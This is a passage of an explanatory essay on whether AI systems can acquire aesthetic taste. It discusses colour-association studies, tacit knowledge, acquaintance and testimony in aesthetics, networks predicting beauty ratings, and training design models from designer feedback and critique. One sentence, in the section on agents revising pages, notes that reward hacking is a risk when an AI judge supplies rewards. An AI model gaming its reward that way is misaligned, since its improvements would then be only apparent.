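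The painters' result is the best experimental support here for the argument from practice, but it doesn't show that painting caused their advantage. People who are more sensitive to colour may be more likely to become painters, and painters also spend a lot of time looking at colour and talking about it. Including curators who look at colour as much as painters do but never paint would have helped separate the effect of looking from the effect of making. The task also involved interpreting phrases, and someone could do that very well and still choose the wrong poster.

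The similarity between colour-blind people and everyone else surprised the researchers, who had expected vision to matter more. In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault, who co-wrote the study, argues that colour-blind people don't learn about colour from words alone, since they have emotions, hear sounds, and see some colours or at least shades of grey. This is a fair reply to the claim that the result proves language is enough. The argument supports the value of having a body and senses, but it gives no particular reason to think that taste has to come from making things.

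The model in this study, GPT-3.5, is now very old. It dates from 2022 and worked only with text, and its immediate successor, GPT-4, did far better on a related task. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of the similarity between pairs of colours, using 93 colours, from 426 people with typical colour vision and from both models. An algorithm then matched the colours in the people's ratings to those in each model's ratings, using only the pattern of similarities, without colour names. It matched 11.8% of the colours correctly for GPT-3.5 and 91.4% for GPT-4, against about 1% by chance. The GPT-4 figure is for a version that received the colours as the six-character codes that web designers use, so it was not shown any colours during the test.

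Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, found that GPT-4 could estimate fairly well how strongly people associate colours with concepts. The model rated how strongly each of 71 colours went with each of 70 concepts, from "carrot" to "justice". Its ratings had an average correlation with people's of 0.70 to 0.76, depending on the method, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human group. The model did worst on concepts with no distinctive colours, which were also the ones people agreed on least. When the researchers used its ratings to choose colours for charts, people could work out what the colours meant, in some cases better than with colours chosen from human ratings.

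Neither team asked GPT-4 to interpret a phrase like "burgundy meeting", so the painters may still be better at this than newer models. But GPT-3.5's failures are weak evidence of what a model can't learn without painting.

### What the records contain

Nobody designed GPT-4 to learn colour associations, but Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that web data contain enough information to learn them. Few people could say why they associate justice with one colour rather than another, so this finding is some evidence that a system can learn tacit knowledge from examples.

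Polanyi described experiments in which people did the same. Researchers briefly showed them nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People began to expect the shock when those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables came before a shock, they named the wrong ones. They had learned from examples and consequences without learning a rule they could state. Training a neural network is roughly similar.

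Polanyi also used faces as an example. Any description of a person fits millions of others, and even the likenesses that the British police of his day built from a set of 550 facial features were only rough clues. Software now recognises faces after training on labelled photographs, although nobody has written down the rules that Polanyi said people could not state. Tacit knowledge can therefore be hard to write down without being hard to learn from pictures.

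A story told by Lemmer-Webber also suggests that exposure alone can shape taste. Readers complained that a blogger's essay about taste sounded machine-written. The blogger reread it, was appalled, and decided they had absorbed the cadence of AI text by reading it and working beside it every day for a year. Lemmer-Webber uses this to warn that AI tools can weaken a person's taste. If so, reading can change taste without deliberate practice, and presumably it can improve taste too.

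A designer who writes as reddxf goes further and says that AI already has taste. Their argument is that they learned taste in an art history class by seeing a great many works, and AI has seen far more. As evidence, they say that most people usually find AI's designs acceptable. That is evidence that AI can predict what people will accept, not that it has taste. In reddxf's view, only humans can see when a strange work is better than an acceptable one, as people did when they heard punk in the 1970s and decided that it mattered. reddxf calls this ability judgement.

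A better reason to worry about the records is that a published poster doesn't show the versions its designer threw away, or why. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar problem in astronomy, where published papers compress or leave out practical knowledge. The researchers had AI agents reproduce published research from beginning to end. In one case, the paper being reproduced contained a correction that affected a later step, but the system didn't connect the two. An astronomer used to such work might have done so without thinking. The researchers hope that models can recover missing knowledge by reproducing papers on a large scale, which they present as a goal for later work.

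The web records some of the design process as well as the finished work, including drafts, tutorials, version histories of software and long arguments about why a redesign failed. Current models also learn from images, so they can connect a complaint about cramped lettering with the lettering itself. But most rejected drafts never leave the designer's computer, so a model trained mainly on published work learns from much more of what designers kept than of what they rejected.

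### Whether revising a page counts as practice

AI agents can now produce their own drafts. An agent building the festival's web page writes the code, opens the page in a browser and takes a screenshot. A vision-language model examines the screenshot and might find that the date overlaps a photograph. The agent changes the code and repeats the process until it finds nothing more to fix.

Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, describe someone learning the image editor Photoshop who puts down the manual and starts tinkering, which looks a lot like making, failing and adjusting. By trying commands, the learner gets a sense of what is possible and what works.

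But the person who tinkers is better at Photoshop the next day. An agent's revisions usually improve the page but not the model, whose internal numbers don't change while it works. The agent can save notes for the next job, but notes are explicit instructions, which by Polanyi's account can't hold everything a skilled person knows. For the loop to count as practice in this sense, developers have to train the model on the results, so that it becomes more likely to do what worked. They can do this with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the versions that turn out better.

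Someone or something then has to decide which versions are better. If the agent judges its own work and can't detect thin lettering, it may revise the page a hundred times and leave the lettering thin. People who work alone have the same problem, which is why Kowalski tells designers to seek criticism from the right person. If an AI judge provides the rewards, reward hacking is also a risk.

An agent also has less contact with materials and users than a human designer does. Little is missing for a web page, because the browser is the real material. But on a printed poster, ink can soak into cheap paper and yellow can fade in a sunny window, and a screenshot shows neither. The agent also doesn't normally find out if the poster led people to arrive at the park on the wrong day. Developers could supply photographs of the printed posters and results from street trials, since human designers learn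 from consequences like these.

Stuart Dreyfus would say that the learner also has to care. In his model, competent people become experts only if they feel responsible for their choices, enjoy their successes and brood over their failures. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which those who stayed detached stopped improving. He also repeats the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess machines are good at reaching their goal but "do not give a damn" about winning.

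Chess is a poor example for the argument that learning a skill requires caring about it. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without having to be made to care, and beat Stockfish, a program already far stronger than any human. Emotion may keep a nurse replaying a mistake until they learn from it, but a training procedure can go over a mistake thousands of times without any emotion. However, a chess program gets a definite result from every game, while the designer of a poster almost never gets one that clear. Caring may matter more in design, where people have to look for evidence of failure without being asked to.

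Designers may also use a style for years, see others copy it, and grow sick of it before the public does, an experience that a training run doesn't provide. reddxf makes a related point about Banksy, whose stencils were easy to copy but suited Britain in the early 2000s, when the public was preoccupied with consumerism and surveillance. Someone had to see that they suited the moment before their success could prove it. A model trained on last year's posters can learn which styles had become stale by then. To spot the next stale style early, it would need a steady supply of new work and some way to detect when the styles it favours have begun to bore people.

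## Whether a judge must see and feel the work

On one influential view in philosophy, even a model with a steady supply of new posters couldn't judge them, because it would not have experienced any of them itself. Richard Wollheim called this view the acquaintance principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) quotes his 1980 statement that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". He added that, with few exceptions, one person can't pass such a judgement on to another.

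The principle fits how people talk. Someone who has only read about Picasso's *Guernica* can say that it hangs in Madrid, but they would sound odd saying that it is harrowing. They could still say, without sounding odd, that a friend found it harrowing.

### Taking someone's word for it

Philosophers mostly discuss the principle through cases of aesthetic testimony, in which one person tells another that a work is good or bad without giving reasons. Pessimists think it is wrong to form an aesthetic belief this way, and optimists think it is fine if the speaker is reliable. *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (Robert Hopkins, 2011) distinguishes the pessimist view that testimony gives no knowledge of whether a work is good, which Hopkins calls unavailability, from the view that it gives such knowledge but using it is improper, which he calls unusability.

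Hopkins thinks unusability is the more promising position. Suppose a friend has recommended forty films and been right about nearly all of them. That record gives you good grounds to believe the friend about the forty-first, and if reasoning from past cases can ever give knowledge, it can here. A pessimist who still objects must have some other rule in mind. Hopkins finds similar rules in working life. A historian may trust a colleague's judgement as much as her own and still not adopt the colleague's conclusion until she has gone through the evidence, because settling such questions is her job.

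The rule in aesthetics might be the acquaintance principle itself, understood as a rule about how people ought to form beliefs rather than about what they can know. Hopkins also considers a rule he calls the Requirement, that a person must grasp what makes the work good, such as the shape and colouring of a pot. A person could satisfy the Requirement without satisfying the acquaintance principle. For example, if every pot with certain proportions were beautiful because of those proportions, someone could work out from measurements that a pot they had never seen was beautiful.

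Pessimism seems to conflict with the sensible practice of choosing films on friends' recommendations. Hopkins replies that the rule lapses when nobody could follow it, and nobody can watch every film before choosing one. He thinks the rule applies again once a person has watched the film, so a viewer who can't decide whether it was any good should not let the friend's opinion settle the question. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Brian Laetz defends testimony by citing the habit of consulting others when one's own feelings are mixed. People often do this after puzzling films, and it is hard to see what they are doing wrong.

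The encyclopedia lists other replies from optimists. Aaron Meskin explains the unease about testimony by saying that people who talk about art are often snobbish or badly informed. That would make aesthetic testimony less reliable than testimony about bus stops, but not different in kind. Malcolm Budd argues that understanding the claim that something is beautiful takes only a general grasp of beauty, just as one can understand that a door is green without having seen its shade. People also seem entitled to believe, on the word of those who saw it, that a lost work was beautiful. The dispute continues. *My Delicate Taste* concludes that none of the main pessimist arguments succeeds, although the intuitions behind them need explaining. Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* argues that a suitably qualified version of Wollheim's principle survives the counterexamples.

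The implications for AI depend on which kind of pessimism is right. If testimony is merely improper to use, the fault lies with the person who relies on a machine's verdict, and the verdict itself may be correct. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen holds a version of this view. He thinks people engage with art mainly because they value the activity of forming judgements, so deferring to someone else is like a marathon runner taking a taxi to the finish line. Like Oliver's worry about ideal critics, this objection matters to people choosing for themselves but not to a festival committee.

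Unavailability would be a bigger problem, since the committee would then learn nothing from the model. Hopkins's argument about the forty films counts against unavailability, provided the model has a record of being right, but that record is hard to establish. Rebecca Wallbank, who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues that a critic's repeated agreement with you mainly shows that the two of you have similar taste. The committee can partly solve this by checking the model's claims about legibility in the street, but it can't check the model's claims about beauty.

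### Descriptions and images

A language model trained only on text can judge *Guernica* only from what other people have written about it. If someone describes a new poster to the model, it can work out some things, for example that black letters six centimetres high on yellow will be readable from across the road. But it can't find a visual fault that the description leaves out, such as an "r" and an "n" set so close together that they look like an "m".

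Some pessimists think that even a complete description of the poster could leave open whether it is any good. They draw on Frank Sibley, who held that no set of plainly describable features, such as colours and measurements, guarantees that a thing is graceful or beautiful. Sibley's view counts against simple rules for beauty more than against learning from examples, which, as with faces, needs no stated rule.

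A vision-language model receives the poster itself, so it has the access that the text-only model lacks. Most defenders of the acquaintance principle accept accurate reproductions as substitutes for original works, and a poster designed on a computer hardly differs from its reproductions. If "first-hand experience" means conscious experience, processing an image may not be enough for the model to have it. But finding the badly spaced letters in the image requires only a system that responds to them.

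The model may still rely partly on hearsay. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), a study of how multimodal models rate faces, argues that their ratings will partly reflect the words people have used about similar faces. It also finds that the models systematically overrate attractiveness. Human students start with borrowed opinions too, so this doesn't rule out a model learning to judge. Tests for Hume's delicacy, which use small changes, would help show whether a model has moved beyond hearsay.

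### A critic who feels nothing

A stronger claim is that a judge of beauty must feel something. Kant thought so, and Gorodeisky (2019) defends a modern version in *The Authority of Pleasure*. She argues that good works deserve a certain pleasure and that people evaluate them by feeling it, though she doesn't think works are good because they please people. She describes a cousin, Melissa, who listened for months to Miles Davis's *Birth of the Cool* on her recommendation. If Melissa then said she believed the album was excellent but didn't enjoy it, Gorodeisky would think Melissa hadn't fully acknowledged its value.

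The pleasure must also be of the right kind. Someone who enjoys Henry James's *The Ambassadors* because the hero reminds them of their uncle is not responding to what makes the novel good. Gorodeisky's opponents include Noël Carroll, who calls the link between appreciating and liking "a contingent matter", and Meskin, who holds that an aesthetic judgement is just a statement that a work has some aesthetic property.

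A hypothetical critic, Ines, has never enjoyed or disliked anything she has looked at. Yet her verdicts always match those of the best judges, even on new kinds of work and before those judges have announced theirs, and she can point to the features that support her verdicts. On Gorodeisky's view, Ines is in Melissa's position with a much better record, while on Meskin's view she judges as well as anyone. Much of this disagreement is about what to call a judgement. Ines can certainly tell better work from worse, and the festival committee should hire her.

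It is harder to explain how Ines came to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that people sometimes judge beauty by induction or on authority, but says that they then rely indirectly on judgements that somebody based on felt responses. Ines must therefore have learned from people who felt something. Similarly, the makers of an instrument that identifies colours had to calibrate it against people who could see, yet it can now sort paint more consistently than those people can. The comparison fails over time, because human colour vision stays much the same from one generation to the next, while styles go stale. Ines keeps up by stipulation, but a real system would need fresh reports from people. So feeling may be necessary for there to be a standard of beauty at all, but the judge who applies the standard can rely on what other people felt.

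Some verdicts may not depend on anyone's pleasure. Hamilton (2019), in *Aesthetic and Artistic Verdicts*, separates aesthetic verdicts, which reflect what people take pleasure in, from artistic verdicts, which reflect what a work achieves. Ines could recognise that a painter had solved a difficult problem of composition without knowing whether anyone enjoyed the painting. Most design judgements are closer to artistic verdicts, since they concern whether a thing does what the brief requires.

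Ines's lack of feeling is no evidence that her verdict on a poster is wrong, though a fault she missed would count against it. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023) warn against a similar mistake in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, which is about how people judge AI's output rather than about AI as a judge. They say that analysing AI-generated media becomes self-defeating if people simply assume that the media lack whatever they are looking for. Their main example is the scientist Douglas Hofstadter's reaction to a text that GPT-4 wrote in his voice about why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter complained that it left out the book's humour and dialogues, which anyone can check. He also said that its artificiality went against his lifelong beliefs, a complaint that no better text could have answered.

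### Predicting beauty ratings from pictures

Nobody has built Ines, but researchers have tested how well systems that feel nothing can predict people's responses. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, used 180 image-processing networks. Most had been trained for tasks such as recognising objects, and none had been trained to predict feelings. The main set contained 900 pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes. One group of 822 people had rated how pleasant and how arousing the pictures were, and another 751 people had rated their beauty. A second set of more than 500 pictures, rated only for beauty, covered art, faces, landscapes and the insides and outsides of buildings.

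A network turns a picture into long lists of numbers, one list for each layer of processing. The researchers left the networks unchanged and looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that matched people's average ratings. They fitted the weights on all the pictures except one, predicted the rating of the missing picture, and repeated this for every picture. They then calculated how much of the variation in ratings the predictions explained, allowing for the fact that the human averages are themselves slightly noisy:

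share explained = (correlation of predictions with ratings)² ÷ (reliability of the ratings)²

For beauty in the main set, the average object-recognition network's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.746, and the ratings had a reliability of 0.989. The network therefore explained 0.746² ÷ 0.989², or about 57%, of the explainable variance. The share was 51% for arousal and 45% for pleasantness. The best network trained without language explained 73%, averaged over the two picture sets and three kinds of rating.

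*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019), the source of the beauty ratings, found that they had a correlation of 0.75 with the other group's ratings of how pleasant the same pictures were. That correlation accounts for about 56% of the variance, close to the average network's 57%. The output of an average network is therefore about as useful for predicting how beautiful people will find a picture as knowing how much pleasure it gave hundreds of other people.

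Training mattered a great deal, since no untrained network did as well as its trained counterpart. Networks trained on pictures alone did as well as those trained on pictures with category names, so the predictions don't depend on labels.

Even the best of these networks left about a quarter of the explainable variation unexplained. In the second set, predictions were much better for faces (average correlation 0.88) than for art (0.45), probably in large part because people agree less about art. Individual ratings were harder to predict than average ratings. For beauty, the correlation with one person's ratings averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.67 to slightly below zero. People with unusual taste were the hardest to predict.

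AI may predict an individual's taste better if it first interviews them about their preferences. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes a system that does this and then predicts the person's ratings more accurately than other people can. Its errors were smaller than the changes in people's own ratings over time.

Conwell and colleagues conclude that perception may shape feelings far more than many psychological theories suggest. The networks had learned to distinguish things in pictures, but the researchers fitted the weights to people's ratings of how they felt to find which distinctions went with beauty. As with Ines, the combined system's standard of taste comes from other people, in this case ordinary people rating photographs rather than the best judges.

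### Predicting them from words

An earlier study, *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024), tested how much of this a description can replace. It used software to caption each of the same 900 pictures, gave only the captions to language models, and predicted beauty from the models' internal numbers using the same method.

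| Input for the prediction | System | Share of beauty ratings explained |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | GPT-2 | 39% |
| Caption | Best pairing of caption software and language model | About 60% |
| Picture | Average of 18 networks trained on pictures alone | 61% |
| Picture | Best network trained on pictures alone | 75% |
| Picture | CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 83% |

Predictions from the best captions were about as accurate as those of an average image network, but much less accurate than those of the best networks. A system that receives only words can therefore make a decent guess at how beautiful people will find a picture, which is more than a strict reading of Wollheim might suggest, although a lot is lost in the description.

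The captions were short, and the language models were small and already old at the time. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that descriptions of pictures predict activity in several visual areas of the brain, in most cases almost as well as the pictures do. That study didn't measure beauty, but it suggests that better descriptions and language models could narrow the gap in the table.

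CLIP's high score also suggests that language helps a system that already receives the picture. In a comparison with the same pictures and network design, training on captions as well as pictures added about 7 percentage points to the share explained. This gain may again come from hearsay, because a caption such as "a beautiful sunset" records what somebody felt.

Current chatbots can also give beauty ratings directly, without anyone fitting weights. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked three leading models of mid-2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to rate 347 pictures on a nine-point scale. The models' average ratings were about 1.3 points higher than people's, but rose almost point for point with them. They were still closer to the human average than a typical person's ratings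 were.

The researchers also asked about emotions and bodily sensations. Both people and models associated beauty with joy and admiration. But people who found a picture beautiful tended to report sensations in the upper abdomen, while the models mostly associated beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet. A model has no body, so its answers can't be reports of bodily sensations, and we can't tell from them whether it feels anything. The results show that a model can come close to people's average beauty ratings and still be wrong about how beauty feels to people.

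The argument from feeling therefore doesn't rule out the first sense of acquiring taste, predicting what people like. It doesn't rule out competent judgement either, unless judgement is defined to include pleasure, and even then what Ines has would be enough for a festival committee. The experiments can't show that any system judges competently, because average ratings of photographs don't measure whether a verdict is sound or a poster suits its brief. The argument does rule out appreciation for any system that feels nothing.

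## What criticism teaches that rankings do not

People can learn what to change in their work from critique, but not from beauty ratings or pairwise comparisons. Design schools rely heavily on critique in their lessons.

### A lesson in architecture

The philosopher Donald Schön analysed one such lesson in *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, a chapter of his 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner*. Quist, who teaches architecture, has given twenty students a brief for a primary school and a plan of its site. After several weeks one of them, Petra, is stuck. She has combined six small classrooms into three larger L-shaped ones, which she likes, but she can't make the building fit the slope.

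Quist thinks Petra is working on the wrong problem. He says the slope is too irregular to give the building its shape, so she should impose a geometry and see what follows. "You should begin with a discipline, even if it is arbitrary," he tells her, adding that she can break it later. He lays tracing paper over her drawing and works out the consequences as he talks. The ground falls by up to fifteen feet across the three classrooms, so he puts them on three levels about five feet apart, roughly the height of the tallest child. The steps between levels leave child-sized nooks. A gallery that Petra had treated as a passage turns out to be central to the plan.

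Petra remarks that you can see at once that a shape is wrong, but that it is very hard to get down to the reason. Quist replies that this is what she is there to learn. In about twenty minutes he has given her at least four kinds of help:

| What Quist provides | Example from the lesson |
|---|---|
| A fault, with its location | The administration block is in the wrong place |
| A reason | In that position it ruins the whole idea of the plan |
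| A demonstrated change | He moves the block, which opens up the space |
| A new view of the problem | She should bring order to the slope instead of looking for order in it |

He also tells her to continue by trying many grids and moving back and forth between the single classroom and the whole plan.

Much of this would be lost in a transcript, so a language model trained only on text would miss it. Quist keeps saying "here" and "this" as he draws, and Schön notes that neither his words nor his lines are clear without the other.

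Schön chose this lesson as an illustration, and it can't show whether Petra's school turned out well or whether she could solve the next problem alone. He concedes that Quist is so fluent that he never visibly makes and corrects a mistake, so a student could easily miss how he reaches his decisions. Even a good critic can have blind spots. Christenson (2007), in *Architectural Knowledge and Iterative Mediating Artifacts*, points out that Quist repeatedly questions Petra's decisions but hardly questions the site.

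### What a single verdict leaves out

Suppose Quist had said only that Petra's second drawing was better than her first. A choice between two options gives the learner at most one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the learner has to guess why one was better.

The two festival posters might differ in ten ways, including colour, letter weight and the amount of empty space. Even if only one of these differences explains why the yellow poster wins, the verdict doesn't show which. Finding it from comparisons alone would take up to four more verdicts on posters that mix features of the two, because each verdict can at best halve the list of possible causes. A critic can identify the cause in one sentence by saying that the white strokes are too thin.

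*LILO* (2025) gives a rough estimate of this advantage, using a system that searches for the option a person wants. In its tests, one statement in ordinary language could be more useful than as many as 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons. The researchers could score the results because they knew the simulated decision-maker's exact preferences, which they could not know for a real festival committee.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) found that critique also helped models solve reasoning problems. Some models had stopped improving under numerical rewards and kept failing the same questions, but they solved some of them when given critiques of their answers. Critiques that indicated only whether the answer was right helped too, so part of the gain may have come simply from a prompt to try again.

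People can also give the wrong reasons for a correct verdict, as in Polanyi's example of the electric shocks. A designer may pick the better of two posters but fault the other for its colour when the problem is its spacing. A learner who believed that explanation would do worse than one who heard only the verdict.

### Apple's experiment with designers

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested whether richer feedback makes better training data. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an openly available coding model, produce 32 web pages for each of about 200 descriptions. They kept the eight pages per description that UIClip, the scoring model Peng and colleagues also used, scored highest, so that designers wouldn't spend time on obvious failures.

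The researchers recruited 21 professional designers with between 2 and more than 30 years of experience. Each spent ten and a half minutes on each of four tasks, in random order:

- Ranking: choose the better designed of two pages or, if both are poor, the better one to start fixing.
- Commenting: write a list of criticisms of one page.
- Sketching: draw boxes or points on a page and attach a comment to each.
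- Revising: edit the page directly in a design program.

The designers produced 1,460 annotations, counting all the feedback on one screen as a single annotation. Ranking was fastest, at almost five choices a minute, while a revision took nearly three and a half minutes. When designers could only write comments, they tended to be general, saying for example that a screen had "poor information hierarchy". Comments attached to a box were shorter and more specific, such as "make this text larger".

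The researchers then turned all the feedback into pairs of pages, with one page in each pair marked as better. Rankings already had this form, and a revised page counted as better than its original. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page to follow the designer's feedback, and the new version was marked as better.

To check the pairs, six members of the research team, all experts in human–computer interaction, picked the page they thought was better designed in each pair. They didn't know which page was preferred in the data or which task the pair came from. Their choices matched the data in 61.7% of 695 verdicts.

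The team also trained a preference model on each of the four kinds of pair and used each one to train a new version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Six team members made 405 comparisons between pages from these four versions, the original model and a version trained with UIClip's scores alone. They did not know which model had made which page.

| Feedback | Annotations | Researchers agreed with the pair | Model trained on it |
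|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of the six |
| Commenting | 152 | 57.3% | No improvement |
| Sketching | 181 | 63.6% | Best of the six |
| Revising | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original model |

Training with UIClip's scores alone improved on the original model. Sketches and revisions brought further gains. Sketching helped more than revising, which Wu and colleagues think is because it yielded about three times as many examples. The sketch-based preference model, which used feedback on only 181 screens, also improved two other code-writing models. The team's judges preferred pages from one of these improved models, Qwen3-Coder, to those from GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model.

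The percentages don't reliably show how well each method conveys a designer's taste, because some pairs were harder to judge than others. Both pages in a ranked pair had passed UIClip's filter, which is why Wu and colleagues expected low agreement. A revised page, by contrast, is the original after a professional has spent several minutes fixing its faults, and most people could pick it out. DesignPref supports this explanation. Its designers only ranked screens, yet two of them agreed 62.4% of the time, nearly as often as Apple's researchers agreed with the pairs made from sketches. The gap between commenting and sketching might be due to chance, since each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points if the 695 verdicts were spread evenly.

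Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking other designers to rank each original page against its revision. If a model learned as much from those rankings as from the revisions, the benefit would come from having better pages to compare rather than from how the designers gave their feedback.

The preference models also never received the designers' reasons. Every comment, sketch and revision reached them as two pages with one marked as better, which is still a single bit of information. Criticism made the pairs more instructive, because the two pages differed mainly where a designer had found fault. It could also produce a page that the original model would have been unlikely to make, whereas ranking only chooses among pages the model has already made. These advantages are real but smaller than what Petra got, because a model in her place would have received two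 drawings without an explanation.

The judges are another weakness. They came from the research team and knew what it hoped to find, though they didn't know which model had made which page. Their taste was also used to evaluate both the data and the finished models. On the ranked pairs, they agreed with the professional designers no more often than chance, so pages that won with these judges might not have won with designers. Each model took part in only about 135 comparisons, so its win rate has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points.

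The poor result for comments may be due more to the model that had to carry them out than to the designers. A model can easily make text larger, but it needs some design judgement to improve a page's hierarchy. Wu and colleagues expected stronger models to benefit more from such comments, and current coding models are far stronger than Qwen2.5-Coder.

### Critique written by models

Designers' time is expensive, so developers would like models to supply the criticism too. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compares critiques by people with critiques by vision-language models (also called multimodal large language models, or MLLMs). The study used 1,227 posts from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback, each with a photograph and three critiques by other users. Nine models, from small ones that run on a single computer to GPT-5.5,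 critiqued the same photographs. The main prompt asked for 50 to 150 words. The models' average lengths ranged from 101 to 151 words, compared with 54 for the people.

For 100 of the posts, four AI judges received the photograph, the photographer's text, one human critique and one model critique, and chose the one that would be more useful to the photographer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge chose the model's critique.

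| Model that wrote the critique | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73 | 39 | 11 | 11 |
| InternVL3-8B | 81 | 38 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95 | 78 | 73 | 52 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91 | 84 | 79 | 67 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 85 |

All four judges placed the two small models below the other four, but they disagreed on whether the small models beat people. A developer who used only GPT-4o would conclude that InternVL3-8B writes far better critiques than people do, while one who used only Claude Opus 5 would conclude the opposite. GPT-4o, the oldest judge, differed most from the other judges. Gemini and Claude made the same choice on 85.8% of pairs, while GPT-4o and Claude agreed on only 52.4%. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o favours the small models because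 many open models learned from its output and so write in its style.

Length also mattered. When the researchers asked for only 30 to 60 words, every judge chose the models' critiques less often, by 6 to 19 points on average. Claude Opus 5 then more often than not chose the human critique over those by Qwen3.5 and Gemma, but all four judges still favoured those by Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5.

These results are AI judges' opinions of what would help a photographer. The study's two human annotators rated only how similar the critiques were in substance, and the photographers were not consulted. The human critiques came from whoever happened to comment on Reddit. The results are good evidence that the strongest models write critiques that other strong models rate highly, but weaker evidence that following those critiques would help a photographer take better pictures.

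Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested how much the models' critiques depended on the photograph. They gave the models the right text with the wrong photograph, or with none, and measured how closely the models' critiques resembled human critiques of the right photograph. The measure turns each text into a list of numbers and gives higher scores to texts on similar topics. GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 with the right photograph, 0.58 with none and 0.54 with the wrong one, while the human critiques scored 0.51 against each other. A critique written without the photograph can therefore resemble the human critiques more closely than they resemble each other.

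Giving a model the correct photograph raised its score by only about 0.03 on average across models and prompts, compared with giving it none. The gain was largest for the two strongest models, at 0.09 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.07 for GPT-5.5, and one small model did slightly better without the photograph. The photographer's own text explains much of why the average gain is small, since someone who asks whether a picture is too dark has already supplied the topic. The score also depends on topics, so advice to brighten the left side would score much the same as advice to brighten the right, although only one of them may be useful. The small gain therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5 mostly ignores the photograph.

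Examples show the difference between small and strong models more clearly than the scores do. One photographer asked about the composition of a butterfly picture, setting aside that the butterfly was out of focus. Two small models dwelt on the focus anyway, while Qwen3.5 acknowledged it and then criticised the flat grey background and tight framing, as the human critics had. Another photographer wondered whether the blur in a night street scene was a mistake. InternVL3-8B praised the blur as intentional, but Kimi K2.6 said that it looked accidental and that the neon sign should have been sharp, and named the lens setting that would have made it sharp.

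Even the strong models covered more topics than people did. People mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques and mood in about 11%, while every model mentioned composition in at least 97% and mood in at least 61%. These figures come from counting keywords, which misses topics described in plain language. In a sample where keywords found mood in 13% of the human critiques, an AI judge found it in 49%, so the real gap is smaller. Still, choosing what to leave out is part of a critic's skill. Quist could have commented on Petra's roof, but he told her not to concentrate on it yet.

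### What learning from critique would require

To learn as Petra did, an AI system would have to identify a real fault and where it is, give a reason that fits the brief, make a change, check that the change helped, and do better on a different job. Researchers have built versions of most of these parts.

*Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (An, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge a graphic design, choose the region at fault and mark its exact position. UICrit, a collection of app screen critiques described in *LikeThis! Empowering App Users to Submit UI Improvement Suggestions Instead of Complaints* (2026), provides training examples. Each critique has a box around the problem and states the expected standard, the fault and a suggested fix.

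It is harder to check whether a model gives the right reason for a judgement. In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on explanations of why a person chose one answer about an interface and rejected the others. People rated the trained model's explanations 3.94 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.56 for GPT-5's. But another model had written the training explanations after seeing each person's answer, so they are plausible but may not be the person's actual reasons.

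In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), a vision-language model criticised finished web pages, and its feedback helped three code-writing models improve them. The gains shrank over repeated rounds, and some pages got worse. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) revises generated pictures and adds a check. After one model criticises a picture and another rewrites the prompt, the system tests the new picture against the original request.

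The system has to train on a lesson to apply it to the next job. *EnGRICH* (2026) keeps more of the reasons than Apple's method did. Its preference model learns from a limited number of human critiques to write specific criteria for each case, then does the same for data that contain only verdicts.

*Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the whole process. A coding agent revises a website in response to criticism. The method then edits the record of how the original model built the site, so that the record leads to the improved version, and trains the model on the edited record. The team, which includes the lead author of the Apple study, compared criticism of 200 websites from four sources: an AI agent that read the code, another that used the sites, 24 people who wrote comments, and an AI model that analysed recordings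 of those people using the sites.

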